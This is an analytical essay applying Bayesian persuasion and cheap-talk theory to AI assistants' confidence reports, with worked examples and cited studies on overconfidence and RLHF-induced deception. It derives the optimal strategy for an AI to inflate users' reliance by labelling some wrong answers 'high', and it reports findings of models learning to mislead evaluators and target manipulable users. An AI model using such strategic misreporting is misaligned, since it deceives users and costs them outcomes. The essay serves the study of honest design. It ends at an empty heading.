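# When an AI Assistant Gains by Misleading Users About Its Reliability

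## The decision to rely on an AI's answer

An AI assistant that answers a question usually gives its user some sign of how likely the answer is to be right, such as a percentage, a label like "high confidence", a warning, or just the wording of the answer. Any such sign is a *reliability report*. The user reads the report and then either relies on the answer or does the task herself. The AI often has better evidence than she does about whether the answer is right, and it controls what she learns of it. If the AI, or the company behind it, gains whenever she relies on the answer, it has a reason to report more confidence than the evidence supports. The theory for such situations is information design, the branch of game theory that studies how a choice of signals shapes someone else's decisions.

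Reliability reports can change what people do if they are accurate. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers hedged every wrong answer and no right ones. Acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right answers hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged, 13 of the 42 hedges were on right answers, and no difference from the unhedged condition was statistically significant. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various confidence and source indicators. The indicators had small effects on people's perceptions of the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

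### The running example

Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0. If she does the task herself, she always succeeds, but the effort reduces her payoff by 0.2, to 0.8. The AI's answer is right with probability 0.6, and she cannot check it before deciding whether to rely on it. The AI has information showing whether this particular answer is right, and it receives a payoff of 1 whenever she relies on the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

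Let *q* be the probability she assigns to the answer being right. Relying on it gives her *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* on average, and doing the task herself gives her 0.8. So she does better to rely when *q* is above 0.8, her *reliance threshold*. At exactly 0.8 she is indifferent, and by the theory's usual convention she then does what the AI prefers, which is to rely.

The threshold depends only on the user's payoffs. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) derives a general formula for cases like that of a software engineer who can delegate a feature to a coding agent or write it herself. If success is worth *r*, doing the work herself takes effort *e* and the AI charges a fee *c*, the threshold is 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. The running example has *r* = 1, *e* = 0.2 and *c* = 0. A fee of 0.1 would raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. If the user found the task more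 tedious, so that *e* was 0.5, the threshold would be 0.5 and she would rely on this AI even without a report.

### What a report does to the user's belief

Before the report, the user's belief that the answer is right is her *prior*, here 0.6. Her belief afterwards is her *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives the one from the other:

posterior = 0.6 × P(report | right) ÷ [0.6 × P(report | right) + 0.4 × P(report | wrong)]

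Here P(report | right) is the share of right answers that carry this report, and P(report | wrong) is the share of wrong ones. To use the formula, she has to know the AI's *reporting rule*, its plan for which report to give in which situation. The report's wording does not affect the calculation. Suppose the AI attaches "I'm sure" to 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then "I'm sure" raises her probability that the answer is right to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82, and she relies on it. If the AI attaches the same words to half of its wrong answers, the probability rises only to 0.73, and she does the task herself. In general, a report leads this user to rely on the answer only if it is at least 2.67 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, because it has to raise the odds from 1.5 to 1 (a probability of 0.6) to 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8).

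That is a demanding standard for ordinary chatbot prose. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge, against 88.9% of their right ones, so right answers were only about 1.2 times as likely as wrong ones to be unhedged. At those rates, the user in the running example would raise her probability that the answer is right from 0.6 to 0.64 if she saw no hedge, and lower it to 0.40 if she saw one. She would do the task herself either way, so the wording would have no value to her.

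A *Bayesian user* knows the reporting rule and updates in this way. A *naive user* takes each report at face value, so she believes an answer is right whenever the AI reports that it is. Both are idealisations. The people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed differed even on what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source, and one took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people chose whether to accept an AI's output or act on their own in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. As they saw the AI succeed and fail, they moved their beliefs in the Bayesian direction, but at about half the Bayesian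 rate. They were learning from results rather than from confidence reports, which may be harder or easier to interpret, but it seems fair to place real users somewhere between the two types.

### Two benchmarks

Suppose first that the AI sends no report. The user's belief stays at 0.6, below her threshold, so she does every task herself. She gets 0.8 and the AI gets 0.

Under *full disclosure*, the AI reports everything it knows about the reliability of each answer, and the user knows that it does. With probability 0.6 the report is "right", and she relies on the answer and gets 1. With probability 0.4 it is "wrong", and she does the task herself and gets 0.8. Her average payoff is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the AI's is 0.6.

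These two cases correspond to the rational baseline and the rational benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The baseline is the best a decision-maker can do by always following the same party, either the human or the AI, and the benchmark is the best she can do when she sees the case-by-case information. The difference between them, here 0.12, is the most that the information can be worth to her. Real users may gain less from it. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants with full information about a set of AI systems delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

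The benchmarks also provide a standard for judging reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that overreliance commonly means adopting a system's output when it is wrong. By that definition, the user who relied on the AI at 0.82 and got a wrong answer over-relied, even though she made the best decision she could. Guo and colleagues object to such definitions and instead compare how often a person follows the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would, given the same information. The running example uses their comparison.

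The figure of 0.92 assumes that the AI knows for certain whether each answer is right. Full disclosure achieves less when the AI knows less than this. If the AI knew only that half of its answers had a 0.9 chance of being right and the other half a 0.3 chance, its overall accuracy would still be 0.6, but the user would get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 and the AI would get 0.5.

The AI does best if the user relies on its answer every time. It would then earn 1, and she would get 0.6, which is less than she gets without the AI. Both benefit when she relies on a right answer, so their interests conflict only over the 40% of answers that are wrong.

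### Why reliance might pay

The simplest source of such an interest is a price per use. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, the AI collects its fee on every delegated task, whether or not the task succeeds. Engagement can create the same interest without a fee. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that AI designers have an incentive to maximise usage as a proxy for profit. Erlei and colleagues argue more generally that providers usually have reason to reveal what is favourable about their systems and hide what is not. These arguments about incentives do not show that any particular company has tuned its confidence scores to increase sales.

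Training can also produce this interest without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the assistant to score well with the reward model. If raters or reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, the assistant learns to leave it out. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedges, but not in favour of emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval of the outputs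 much more than their correctness, and human evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated users' approval and found that, even if only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behave well with the rest.

Newer work gives human approval a smaller role in causing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that a model of human preferences sometimes favoured sycophantic answers over truthful ones. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through training and found that most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training, which raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons.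 *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers people preferred in three datasets were only modestly more validating, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. These results do not overturn the earlier ones about hedges and confidence scores, because an assistant could flatter a user's opinions while reporting its own reliability faithfully. Approval training remains a plausible source of inflated reports, probably one of several. The analysis assumes only that the AI gains when users rely on it, and its "earnings" may be money or whatever its training rewarded.

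### Honest error and strategic misreporting

An AI that overstates its reliability may be misreporting what it believes, or it may be wrong about itself. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing what is true, what the model believes, and what it states. A model is accurate when its beliefs match the truth and honest when its statements match its beliefs. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, believes it is right 75% of the time, and reports 90%. It overstates its reliability by 30 points, of which 15 are honest error and 15 are misreporting. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a football referee who passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call makes a false statement honestly.

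Honest error seems common, and it can be large. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3% of them. All the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated their success on coding tasks. All the models in *Blind Spots* (2026) overestimated their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of its two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 did so by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. None of these studies rewarded the models for being relied on, so error is the natural explanation, but an inflated estimate alone is not enough to establish its cause. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*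 (2025) notes that researchers cannot define "honesty" operationally when they have no insight into what a model takes to be true. One way around this is to tell the model its true chance of success and see what it reports, as Arghal and colleagues did.

Better self-assessment reduces honest error, but it does not help when an AI knows the truth and gains by reporting something else. The running example excludes honest error by assuming that the AI knows whether it is right, so any gap between the facts and its reports comes from its incentives.

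An AI can mislead users without lying. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it, so either can occur without the other. An AI that labels a wrong answer "right" is lying, but a user who knows that it labels every answer "right" learns nothing from the label and forms no false belief. An AI that omits a warning its user has learned to expect may deceive her without stating anything false.

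### The user's objection

A user who knows that the AI gains from her reliance may object that this incentive cannot be much of a threat to her, because she will discount what the AI reports.

Users can sometimes correct for exaggeration. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) describes a setting, with no upper limit on the true state, in which the sender always exaggerates. A sophisticated receiver can still recover the truth by reversing the exaggeration, but naive receivers are deceived. The same correction can work when the error is honest. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled 3 of the 8 conjectures to which it gave chances in the 80s, and 2 of the 42 to which it gave chances in the 50s. A mathematician who knew this record could read "over 80%" as about 40%, although eight problems are a thin basis for the correction.

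Discounting works only if the inflated reports still differ between good answers and bad ones. In the running example, the AI can send "right" with every answer. This is called *pooling*, and it leaves the user unable to work out from the report whether an answer is right. The naive user relies on the AI every time and gets 0.6, while the AI earns 1. The Bayesian user ignores the report, does the task herself and gets 0.8, as she would if the AI had stayed silent. She avoids the naive user's loss, but she still cannot tell which answers are right, so she misses the extra 0.12 she would get from full disclosure. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the AI's position, most of the naive user's loss was of this kind, which discounting cannot recover.

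Her scepticism also hurts the AI, which earns nothing instead of the 0.6 it would have earned under full disclosure. It would gain if she believed its report of "right" when its answer is right, but once she believes that report, it also gains by sending it with wrong answers. Whether it can avoid this problem depends on *commitment*, meaning that something binds it to a reporting rule before it learns whether its answer is right. Without commitment, if its reports do not directly affect its payoff and she cannot check them, they are *cheap talk*, and she has good reason to discount them. If the AI can bind itself and she knows the rule, it may still be able to gain. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow) shows that a sender who commits in advance can sometimes profit even when the receiver is perfectly rational.

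## Finding the reports that serve the AI best

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a prosecutor and a judge to explain how a sender can gain when the receiver is rational. A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. He decides what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

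If the investigation revealed nothing, the judge would acquit everyone, and if it revealed everything, she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that produces an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so 30 from each group get the incriminating result. A defendant with that result is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She has no better verdict given the result, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximise convictions.

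The prosecutor gains because he loses nothing from the other result. It makes the judge certain that the defendant is innocent, but she would have acquitted that defendant anyway. Clearing 40 innocent people makes the incriminating result credible enough for the judge to convict the other 60 defendants. She reaches a just verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

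### From signals to beliefs

An investigation can be designed, or a reliability report worded, in endless ways. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the search manageable by looking at the beliefs that signals produce instead of the signals themselves. Bayes' rule requires only that the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to her prior, a condition called *Bayes plausibility*. In the prosecutor's case, the judge's belief in guilt is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to her prior of 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). A sender therefore cannot raise a Bayesian receiver's belief on average, and can raise it in some cases only by lowering it in others.

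There is no further condition. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it, and Bayes' rule run backwards identifies that signal:

P(signal | state) = P(state | signal) × P(signal) ÷ P(state)

For innocent defendants and the incriminating result, this is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7, as above. A sender also never needs more signals than the receiver has actions, because he can replace his signals with recommended actions that she is willing to follow. An AI facing one user with a known threshold therefore needs only two reports, such as "high" and "low", and would gain nothing more from a percentage scale.

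We can find the best set of posteriors on a graph with the receiver's belief on the horizontal axis and the sender's payoff when the receiver holds that belief on the vertical axis. The prosecutor's graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. Suppose a straight line joins two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior. The line's height at the prior is the sender's average payoff from a signal that produces those two beliefs, since Bayes plausibility fixes how often each occurs.

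A string stretched tight over the top of the graph gives the highest such line. It traces the *concave closure*, the smallest concave function that never falls below the payoff curve. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get, and the points where it touches the graph on either side of the prior are the beliefs he should produce. If the string touches the graph at the prior itself, he gains nothing by sending information. In the prosecutor's case, the string rises from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the conviction rate found above.

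### The best rule in the running example

The AI in the running example has a payoff of the same shape, with the step at the user's reliance threshold of 0.8. The string climbs from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.8, a slope of 1.25, so at the prior of 0.6 its height is 0.75. The AI should produce a belief of 0.8 three-quarters of the time and a belief of 0 the rest of the time. Running Bayes' rule backwards gives the reports:

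- P("high" | right) = 0.8 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 1
- P("high" | wrong) = 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.4 = 0.375

So the AI reports "high" on every right answer and on 37.5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 60 are right and get "high", 15 are wrong and get "high", and 25 are wrong and get "low". The user relies on the 75 answers marked "high", of which 80% are right. Her payoff over the 100 answers is 60 × 1 + 15 × 0 + 25 × 0.8 = 80, or 0.8 per answer.

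Compared with full disclosure, the AI's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and the user's falls from 0.92 to 0.8, which is no more than she gets without the AI. These figures assume the AI has committed to the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with a Bayesian receiver gives the sender a higher payoff, with or without commitment, so the AI cannot get more than 0.75.

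The rule has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow find in a wide class of such problems. First, when the user takes the action that serves the AI least, she is certain it is right. If any right answers were reported as "low", the AI could report them as "high" instead, which would increase her reliance and make "high" more credible. Second, when she relies on the AI, she is exactly indifferent between relying and not relying. If "high" left her strictly better off relying, the AI could report "high" for a few more wrong answers and she would still rely. A car salesman can use the same method by saying frankly that a given car is wrong for certain buyers. His candour raises the remaining customers' confidence, ideally just enough that they buy, and the firm captures the whole gain.

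It is debatable whether this user has been misled. She holds no false belief, because she knows that "high" means an 80% chance of a good answer. But she can't tell the 15 bad answers from the 60 good ones, although the AI could have told her which were which. Someone who audited only the "low" reports would find no distortion, because all of it is in the "high" reports.

This rule leaves the AI no room for error. If it marked 40% of its wrong answers "high" instead of 37.5%, the user's posterior would be 0.79 and she would stop relying on it altogether. An AI unsure of her exact threshold might leave a margin, so its uncertainty gives her some protection. If it aimed for a posterior of 0.85, for example, she would rely on about 71% of its answers and get about 0.84.

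Better accuracy does not help her much either. Under full disclosure, she would get 0.95 from an AI that was right 75% of the time, compared with 0.92 from one that was right 60% of the time. Under the AI's best rule she gets 0.8 in both cases, because the extra right answers let the AI get her to rely on more of its wrong ones. The share of answers she relies on rises from 75% to 94%, and the AI gets the whole benefit of the improvement. Above 80% accuracy, she relies on the AI by default, so reports could only reduce her reliance and the AI has no use for them.

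### When honesty pays best

The graph also shows when a self-interested AI should disclose everything. If the payoff curve is convex (bends upwards), a straight line between any two of its points lies on or above the curve. The AI then does best by spreading the user's beliefs as far apart as possible, to 0 and 1, which is full disclosure. If the curve is concave, the lines lie on or below it, and the AI does best by staying silent. The step in the running example is neither convex nor concave, which is why its solution lies between full disclosure and silence.

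The AI's payoff curve is a step when every user has the same threshold and the AI knows it. Real users differ in how tedious they find a task and in what a mistake would cost them, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that such private information smooths the sender's payoff curve. Curello and Sinander (2022) explain in *The comparative statics of persuasion* that the sender's payoff at belief *m* is then the share of receivers whose thresholds lie below *m*. The shape of this distribution of thresholds determines the best report.

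Assume the prior is still 0.6 and the AI cannot tell the users apart. Under full disclosure, every user relies on the right answers and none relies on the wrong ones, so the AI earns 0.6 whatever the users' thresholds are. Under silence, every user believes an answer is right with probability 0.6, and the AI earns the share of users who rely on it at that probability.

| Share of users who rely at belief *m* | Average threshold | AI's payoff from silence | AI's payoff from full disclosure | AI's best rule |
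|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m*² | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.60 | Full disclosure |
| *m* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Any rule, all earn 0.60 |
| √*m* | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.60 | Silence |
| 3*m*² − 2*m*³ | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | "High" on all right answers and half of the wrong ones, earning 0.675 |

In the first row, most users are hard to satisfy. At a belief of 0.6 only 36% of users rely on the AI, so it needs to make them certain, which it can do only by being honest about its failures. In the third row, most users are easy to satisfy. 77% already rely on the AI when it stays silent, and if it disclosed its failures, none of them would rely on its wrong answers. Silence leaves these users worse off. For example, a user with a threshold of 0.5 gets 0.6 from a silent AI and would get 0.8 from one that disclosed.

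The second and fourth rows have the same average threshold but different best rules. The thresholds in the second row are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the AI has no reason to prefer any report to any other. The thresholds in the fourth row bunch around 0.5, which makes the curve S-shaped, convex at first and then concave. The string leaves the curve at 0 and touches it again at 0.75, so "high" should mean a 75% chance of being right. Predicting an AI's incentives therefore requires knowing how its users' thresholds are distributed, not just their average.

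The table still assumes that the AI knows for certain whether each answer is right. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) study a sender who may be uncertain. In their model the receiver acts if the expected state, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold that only he knows. If the state is the AI's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, this becomes a model of reliability reports. They show that if the density of the thresholds is log-concave, which covers most familiar single-peaked distributions, the sender does best to reveal every state below some cut-off and give the same message for all those above it. An AI following this rule would report "30%" or "45%" accurately but describe everything from, say, 65% upwards as "high confidence". If all users become more reluctant to rely on the AI, the cut-off rises and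 they learn more.

Kolotilin and colleagues also show that the sender gains nothing by asking each receiver for his threshold and tailoring the information to the reply. Receivers would choose their answers to get the information they wanted, and one reporting rule for everyone can do as well as the best tailored scheme. This result depends on receivers having only two actions and on payoffs being linear in the state.

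It also depends on the thresholds staying private. Suppose the AI could infer each user's threshold, perhaps from her past behaviour. Among the hard-to-satisfy users in the first row of the table, the 36% with thresholds below 0.6 rely without any report. For a user with a higher threshold *t*, the AI can use the rule from the running example and get her to rely 0.6/*t* of the time. Average reliance is then 84%, compared with 60% when the AI cannot tell users apart. Honest reporting is therefore the AI's best policy for this population only while thresholds are private. Once the AI can infer them, no user does better than she would by choosing without a report.

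### Measuring the curve with real people

The convexity test requires only a curve showing how people behave at each probability they are shown, so users need not be Bayesian. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimated such curves in a fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false after seeing an AI's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They could also search for evidence themselves.

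The share of correct judgements was approximately a convex function of the estimate shown. Showing the AI's estimate in full should therefore produce the most accurate judgements among policies that leave every decision to a person. In a second stage with 2,000 people, 72.3% of judgements were correct under full disclosure, against 68.9% when participants saw no AI estimate. Participants responded less to the AI than ideal Bayesians would, but the first-stage curve still predicted the accuracy of all five tested policies to within 1.6 percentage points.

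Agarwal and colleagues then used the first-stage data to work out the best policy for a designer who wanted people to agree with the AI. The curve for agreement was not convex, and the best policy without automation was to merge all estimates into two signals, split at about 0.52. Both calculations used the same people and the same AI, so changing the designer's goal alone changed the best report from a full probability scale to a binary one. The binary policy was not one of the five the researchers tested, so its effect on agreement remains a prediction. Agreement also differs from reliance in the running example, because a participant could agree with the AI that a statement was false.

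Coarse reports don't prove that the designer is self-serving, however. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes merging AI signals into fewer categories to help users make better decisions despite their cognitive biases. In the fact-checking experiment, a three-level "stoplight" report did as well as the full estimate, with 72.5% correct.

All these predictions assume that people respond to the probability a report conveys, not to its wording. That was a reasonable approximation when every report was a number whose meaning the experimenters had explained. It may hold less well for chatbot prose, or for the users who thought a confidence percentage meant the share of the answer that was accurate.

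### An AI with a mixed goal

So far the AI's payoff has not depended on how well the user does. Most developers would say they give this some weight, if only because they want satisfied customers. Now let the AI's payoff be *w* times its payoff from reliance plus (1 − *w*) times the user's payoff, again with a single user whose threshold is 0.8.

Start from full disclosure and change the report on one wrong answer from "low" to "high". The user now relies on it, which adds *w* to the AI's payoff. She gets 0 where she would have got 0.8, which subtracts 0.8 × (1 − *w*). The change pays if

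*w* > 0.8 × (1 − *w*), that is, if *w* > 4/9.

The same calculation applies to each further wrong answer, until "high" has lost so much credibility that any further loss would make her stop relying on it. The AI therefore discloses everything when *w* is below 4/9 and marks 37.5% of its wrong answers "high" when *w* is above 4/9. Comparing the totals gives the same threshold, since full disclosure gives the AI 0.6*w* + 0.92(1 − *w*) and the other rule gives it 0.75*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), which are equal at *w* = 4/9.

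It is reassuring that an AI can put 40% of its goal's weight on being used and still have no reason to distort its reports. But its behavior changes suddenly at a weight of 4/9, where the user's payoff drops from 0.92 to 0.80. No one could tell from the AI's reports at a weight of 0.40 what it would do at 0.45.

The switching point depends on how much the user loses from a mistake. If doing the task herself is worth *t* to her, the AI starts to mislabel when *w* exceeds *t*/(1 + *t*), which is 1/3 for a user with a threshold of *t* = 0.5, 1/6 for one with *t* = 0.2, and never more than 1/2. So the same AI, with the same goal, might report honestly to people who could easily do the work themselves and dishonestly to people who would struggle with it.

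When thresholds vary and the AI cannot observe them, the change can be gradual. For the users in the last row of the table, the AI discloses fully until *w* reaches 1/3. After that, the share of wrong answers it marks "high" grows smoothly, to 17% at *w* = 1/2 and 50% at *w* = 1. Kolotilin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where the cut-off below which the sender reveals everything rises steadily with the weight it puts on the receiver's payoff.

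Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example that shows which conflicts of interest matter. A lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician, who wants the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average, with weight α on the socially best policy and 1 − α on a fixed policy that the interest group prefers. The lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below. It makes no difference how extreme the group's preferred policy is, because an extreme preference makes the lobbyist unhappier with every outcome by an amount that no choice of study can change. A flat subscription fee likewise gives an AI no reason to distort its reports, however large the fee is, as long as the reports don't affect whether users keep paying it.

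### How closer interests can mean less information

Bringing the interests of the sender (here, the AI) and the receiver (the user) closer together can make the reports better or worse, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show. When the receiver responds to information more as the sender would like, the sender has more reason to provide it. But the receiver is also easier to persuade, so the sender can do it with less information.

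The running example shows the second effect. Suppose the task becomes more tedious, so that doing it herself is worth only 0.7 to the user. Her interests are now closer to the AI's, because she wants to rely on it at every belief where she did before and at some lower ones. An AI that gains only from reliance now marks 64% of its wrong answers "high" instead of 37.5%, because "high" needs to mean only a 70% chance of being right. If doing the task herself is worth 0.6 or less, the AI tells her nothing. A user who has lost the skill or patience to work without the AI would therefore get less informative reports when she depends on it most.

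The mixed goal brought the AI's interests closer to the user's by giving the AI a share in the user's payoff, and this had a favourable effect on disclosure. Curello and Sinander show how far this generalises. Adding a fixed multiple of the receiver's payoff to the sender's makes the sender's payoff curve more convex, in a sense they define. When there are only two states, such as a right and a wrong answer, a more convex curve leads to reports that are at least as informative, whatever the prior. With more than two states, this conclusion needs further conditions on the shape of the curve, although an S-shape is enough.

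Their result does not cover every kind of concern for the user. A developer might care most about the cases in which users can expect little, and so put less value on raising an expected payoff that is already high. Curello and Sinander prove that this kind of concern can lead the sender to reveal strictly less. Information makes users' expected payoffs vary more from one report to another. Under full disclosure, the user in the running example expects 1 after one report and 0.8 after the other. A developer who dislikes that variation has a reason to withhold the reports that cause it, even though users would be better off on average with them.

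## Checking whether the AI can bind itself to honest reporting

The AI's best rule in the running example earns it 0.75 per answer, but only if the AI keeps to it. Under the rule, the AI reports "low" on 25 of every 100 answers, and on each of those it would gain by reporting "high" instead. An AI that is free to choose therefore reports "high" every time, so the user ignores its reports and the AI earns 0.

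A promise of full honesty, which would be worth 0.6 to the AI, fails for the same reason. The user has less to gain from commitment. She gets 0.8 if the AI cannot bind itself, and the same if it binds itself to the rule it prefers. She gets 0.92 only if something binds the AI to full honesty.

Some AIs do not need to be bound to honest reporting. The AI with a mixed goal discloses everything under commitment if its weight *w* on reliance is below 4/9. With a weight that low, it also prefers to report "low" once it has learned that an answer is wrong, so the user can believe its reports without any commitment. In this example, commitment matters only for an AI that has a reason to distort its reports, but the user cannot observe *w*.

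### Cheap talk

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of communication without commitment in 1982. In their model, a sender knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a cheap-talk message to a receiver. The receiver then chooses an action, which she wants to match *t*. The sender wants it to match *t* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias.

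Let *t* be the AI's chance of being right, and let the action be how heavily the user relies on the answer, for example by checking it less. An AI with a bias of 0.05 does best if she acts as if its chance were five percentage points higher than it is. If she took exact percentages at face value, the AI would inflate them, so only rough categories can be credible. The most informative credible set has three categories: below 13%, from 13% to 47%, and above 47%. The user responds to each by acting on its midpoint, which is 7%, 30% or 73%. An AI whose true chance is 40% would do best if she acted on 45%. The closest midpoint to that is 30%, so the AI reports the correct category.

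Each category is 20 points wider than the one below it (four times the bias), so the reports are vaguest where the AI is most confident. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the reports can't convey any information. However small the bias, there is also an equilibrium, called *babbling*, in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, so even an AI with good intentions could be disbelieved.

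Categories can still be informative when the AI has a small bias, because its interests partly overlap with the user's. The slightly biased AI does worse if the user relies heavily on an answer with a 5% chance of being right. The AI in the running example gains whenever she relies on an answer, right or wrong, so none of its categories would be informative.

### Partial commitment

A commitment may also hold only some of the time. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) model this in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. The sender announces a reporting rule, then learns the true state and can privately revise its report. With probability ρ the receiver gets the report that the announced rule produced. Otherwise she gets the revised one, and she cannot tell which she has. The model reduces to cheap talk when ρ is 0 and to Bayesian persuasion, which assumes full commitment, when ρ is 1.

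In the running example, the AI always revises its report to "high" if "high" gets the user to rely. The most it can do to make "high" credible is to announce full honesty. Then, of 100 answers, "high" goes to all 60 right ones and, through revisions, to 40 × (1 − ρ) wrong ones. The user relies on "high" if

60 ÷ [60 + 40 × (1 − ρ)] ≥ 0.8

This requires 40 × (1 − ρ) to be no more than 15, so ρ must be at least 0.625, meaning the user acts on "high" only if at least 62.5% of reports follow the committed rule. If ρ is lower, neither the AI nor the user gains anything even when the AI announces that it will be perfectly honest.

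Above 62.5%, the AI can announce a rule that also puts "high" on some wrong answers. If 80% of reports follow the rule, revisions put "high" on 8 wrong answers, and the rule can put it on 7 more while keeping the total at 15. So the AI earns 0.75 at any level of commitment from 62.5% upwards, and 0 at any level below. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that such abrupt drops can occur in a more general model, where a sender commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. It also shows that a receiver can gain when the sender's influence over the report grows. The user in this example doesn't gain, since she gets 0.8 on both sides of the drop.

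Fréchette and colleagues also consider verifiable reports, which the sender can withhold but not fake. Suppose the AI can prove that an answer is right, prove that it is wrong, or stay silent. Without commitment, it proves every right answer right, so the user can tell from its silence which ones are wrong. The AI can do better if it can commit to staying silent about all its right answers and proving most of its wrong answers wrong. It then stays silent about 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the user relies on all of them.

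The AI promises to withhold good news because its silence is worth trusting only if it covers enough right answers. When the AI gets the chance to revise, it breaks this promise by staying silent about wrong answers and proving that right ones are right. (The model assumes that a sender with good news tells the truth when it has nothing to lose by doing so.) If ρ is the probability that the AI cannot revise, silence covers only 60 × ρ right answers and at least 40 × (1 − ρ) wrong ones. The user can rely on silence only if ρ is at least 0.727. Below that, the AI discloses everything.

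| Share of reports that follow the announced rule | AI's payoff, unverifiable reports | User's payoff, unverifiable reports | AI's payoff, verifiable reports | User's payoff, verifiable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 65% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Whether or not the AI can lie, it uses commitment to hide 15 wrong answers among 60 right ones. When its reports are unverifiable and it can lie, the user would believe nothing without commitment, so commitment gives her more information. When its reports are verifiable and it can only stay silent, she would otherwise learn everything, so commitment leaves her with less.

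The table also shows that commitment never raises this user's payoff when the AI chooses the rule. Commitment can help her if someone else chooses the rule. Suppose a regulator requires the AI to announce a rule of full honesty, and the AI's unverifiable reports follow it 80% of the time. She then relies on 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones and does the other 32 tasks herself, which gives her a payoff of about 0.86 per answer.

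### The laboratory experiment

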